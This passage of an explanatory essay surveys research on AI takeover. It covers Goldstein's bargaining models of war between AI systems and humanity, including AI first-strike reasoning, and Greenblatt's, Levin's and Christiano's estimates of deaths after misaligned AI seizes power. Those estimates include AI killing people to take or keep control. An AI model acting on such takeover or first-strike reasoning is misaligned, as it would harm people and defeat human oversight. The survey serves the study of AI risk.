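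Oil states have, however, treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Oman built clinics and schools, and its child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept most of the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109. These figures make it hard to believe the claim in *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their interest in doing so, that Oman is among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

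Norway is another exception, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Institutions can therefore keep serving people after the economic reason to do so weakens. But even a very rich oil state needs some of its people to run it, so none of these governments could do without them entirely.

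The oil comparison is much better evidence about neglect than about deliberate killing. Thousands of children died in Equatorial Guinea who would probably have lived in Oman, but their government did not set out to kill them. The United States had little economic use for the people on its reservations in 1900, yet their numbers grew over the following century. Rich countries also support many pensioners who will never work again, but pensioners can vote and often have working relatives, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people with no influence would fare.

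Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), agrees that competition between cultures has so far favored those that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this pressure would disappear if AI made human labor obsolete. But he finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI systems don't do what people want or a small group takes power. Otherwise, people could own shares, have trustworthy AI systems invest for them, and tax the machines' earnings. Keeping everyone alive would cost very little in such a rich economy.

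Defenders of the paper reply that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but in a fully automated economy they could not. Davidson's exception also matters most for deliberate killing, because if a few people control the machines, everyone else depends on the goodwill of those few and on whatever power the rest have kept.

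Duvenaud is more pessimistic than Davidson. A summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin describes people in a machine-run economy as "meddlesome parasites" and reports that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. The figure is his personal judgment. It covers the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen without mass killing.

#### When people can still rebel

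Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity partly to its rulers' fear of revolt, which suggests that people without economic value might protect themselves by remaining dangerous. In the economic model of mass killing, however, this works only if killing them would require a destructive war.

Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this protection. They argue that a frightened ruler who starts paying for welfare could later return to repression, and that surveillance and cheap drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Drones that need no pilots could also concentrate power again, reversing a change that Drago and Laine trace to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron allowed states to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated.

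In the same model, people can be in more danger when they have a small chance of rebelling successfully than when they are completely helpless. The most dangerous time could therefore be the transition, when rulers no longer need people but still fear them. Afterward, people might survive only if their rulers cared enough about them to let them have the resources they consumed.

Soares compares this position with that of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars replaced them. Many of those that remain are alive because some people like horses. Human rulers have much stronger feelings about other humans, but they include hatred as well as affection. No longer needing labor would not weaken a leader's wish for revenge or belief that a minority was plotting treason.

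### Bargaining between AI systems and people

Goldstein asks whether AI systems with roughly human levels of power would go to war with humanity if the two sides had conflicting goals. Like Gartzke, he starts from the theory that both sides should prefer a deal to a wasteful war. Suppose they disagree over resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20. Going to war is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each side, so both would gain from any division that gave each more than 40.

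Such a deal requires the sides to agree roughly on each side's chance of winning. If each believed it had a 70 percent chance, each would demand at least 56, and the two demands would add up to more than the available resources. Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind because nobody could judge the strength of an AI army from test scores or past wars. People might also refuse to believe that software could defeat them.

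A deal must also last. AI systems are likely to grow stronger, and people may fear that the systems will demand better terms later. In an invented example, the resources are worth 100 every year for ten years, and a war in any year would reduce them by a fifth from then on. People have an even chance of winning today but only a 10 percent chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 80 × 10 = 400 to them. If they wait, the AI systems will insist on at least 0.9 × 80 = 72 in every later year, which leaves people no more than 28. Even if people got everything in the first year, peace would be worth at most:

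100 + 9 × 28 = 352

People would therefore do better to attack at once. The AI systems could work this out too, which would give them a reason to strike first.

Goldstein argues that a war between humans might be limited once it has begun because enemies can often recognize the same boundaries without negotiating, such as a river, a national border or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each side knows that if it bombs enemy cities, the enemy can bomb its cities in return. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing equivalent to threaten. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

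Without that symmetry, AI systems would have one less reason for restraint, but they would still need a motive to kill civilians, such as forcing a human government to surrender or stopping people from sabotaging their power supply. Reciprocity has also restrained human armies less than the argument implies, since states killed no fewer civilians when both sides had signed treaties on the laws of war. It may have done more to limit the use of particular weapons, such as poison gas.

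People could also threaten things AI systems value. Goldstein mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists" of retaliation, which could match each human city with a cluster of computers. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and allowing them to own property and trade with people. Trade would give both sides more to lose from a war, but it would help less if AI systems wanted nothing people could make. None of this applies to AI systems vastly stronger than humanity, which Goldstein compares to people stepping on anthills, because they would have no need to bargain.

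### Guesses about deaths after an AI takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that act seriously against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He calls the subject very speculative, and all estimates on this question, including his, are judgments rather than measurements.

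Greenblatt gives three main causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth makes Earth unlivable | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| AI systems kill people to take power or keep it | 5%, if industry has not caused extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |
| AI systems want people dead, or want to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

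He combines them into a 25 percent chance that everyone dies and a 75 percent chance that about 35 percent of people do:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Most of the expected deaths in these estimates are a by-product of industry. AI systems expanding as fast as possible might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. They would avoid this only if they had some reason to protect people, but Greenblatt thinks a very weak reason would usually be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach.

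He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this much motivation at about 85 percent. They might care slightly about people because of their training, or expect other civilizations to reward them for sparing humanity. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a weak motivation would fail anyway, for instance because the AI systems were impatient or competing with one another:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

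A reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at only 10 to 15 percent. Using the middle of that range lowers the result from 68 percent to about 10 percent and makes death from industrial growth the normal outcome. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about the values of AI systems that nobody has built.

Slight concern for people would do much less to prevent deliberate killing during the takeover, because sparing people could then make the AI systems lose. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people for this reason. A very powerful system could disarm humanity without much bloodshed. A weaker one might need to cause a pandemic to win, or might kill people to keep survivors from taking power back, much as armies kill civilians when they cannot find or defeat an enemy in any other way. Its failed takeover attempts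 could also kill many people, but it might spare some because it still needed human allies.

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, thinks that outcomes in the middle are unlikely. People would fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep deaths low for a long time, but deaths can rise quickly once these defenses fail. Levin compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, because AI systems that defy people today often behave erratically.

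Levin's guesses cover all futures with superintelligent AI, including those without a takeover:

- a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo
- an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent

If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, well above Greenblatt's 50 percent. But the figure seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers. If about half of the people die in the middle outcome, the calculation is:

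(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If they made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last group, the expected share of deaths after a takeover would fall to about 70 percent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they count different events.

Levin's argument about resistance gives deliberate killing a larger role than Greenblatt's estimates do. If people fight to stop an industry that is destroying their food supply, the AI systems have a military reason to kill them, whatever the systems' original goals. How many people they kill would still depend on whether they could disarm people without killing them. Greenblatt assumes that AI systems would hold effectively all power by the time industrial growth became deadly, so people might no longer be able to resist much.

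Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had given similar numbers in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Like Greenblatt, he thought keeping people alive would take few resources, and he noted that humanity already spends far more than a trillionth of its resources on causes such as protecting the environment. He therefore thought it fairly unlikely that AI systems would kill everyone out of pure indifference.

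Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. AI systems as a whole would gain almost nothing by finishing an industrial expansion a few days sooner. But if two are at war, the one that builds faster may win most of the resources, so each has a strong reason to take people's land and energy immediately. Most of these deaths would be a by-product of this competition, though a system might also kill people to stop them from helping its rival. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep humanity alive might still not accept a short delay that could lose it the war.
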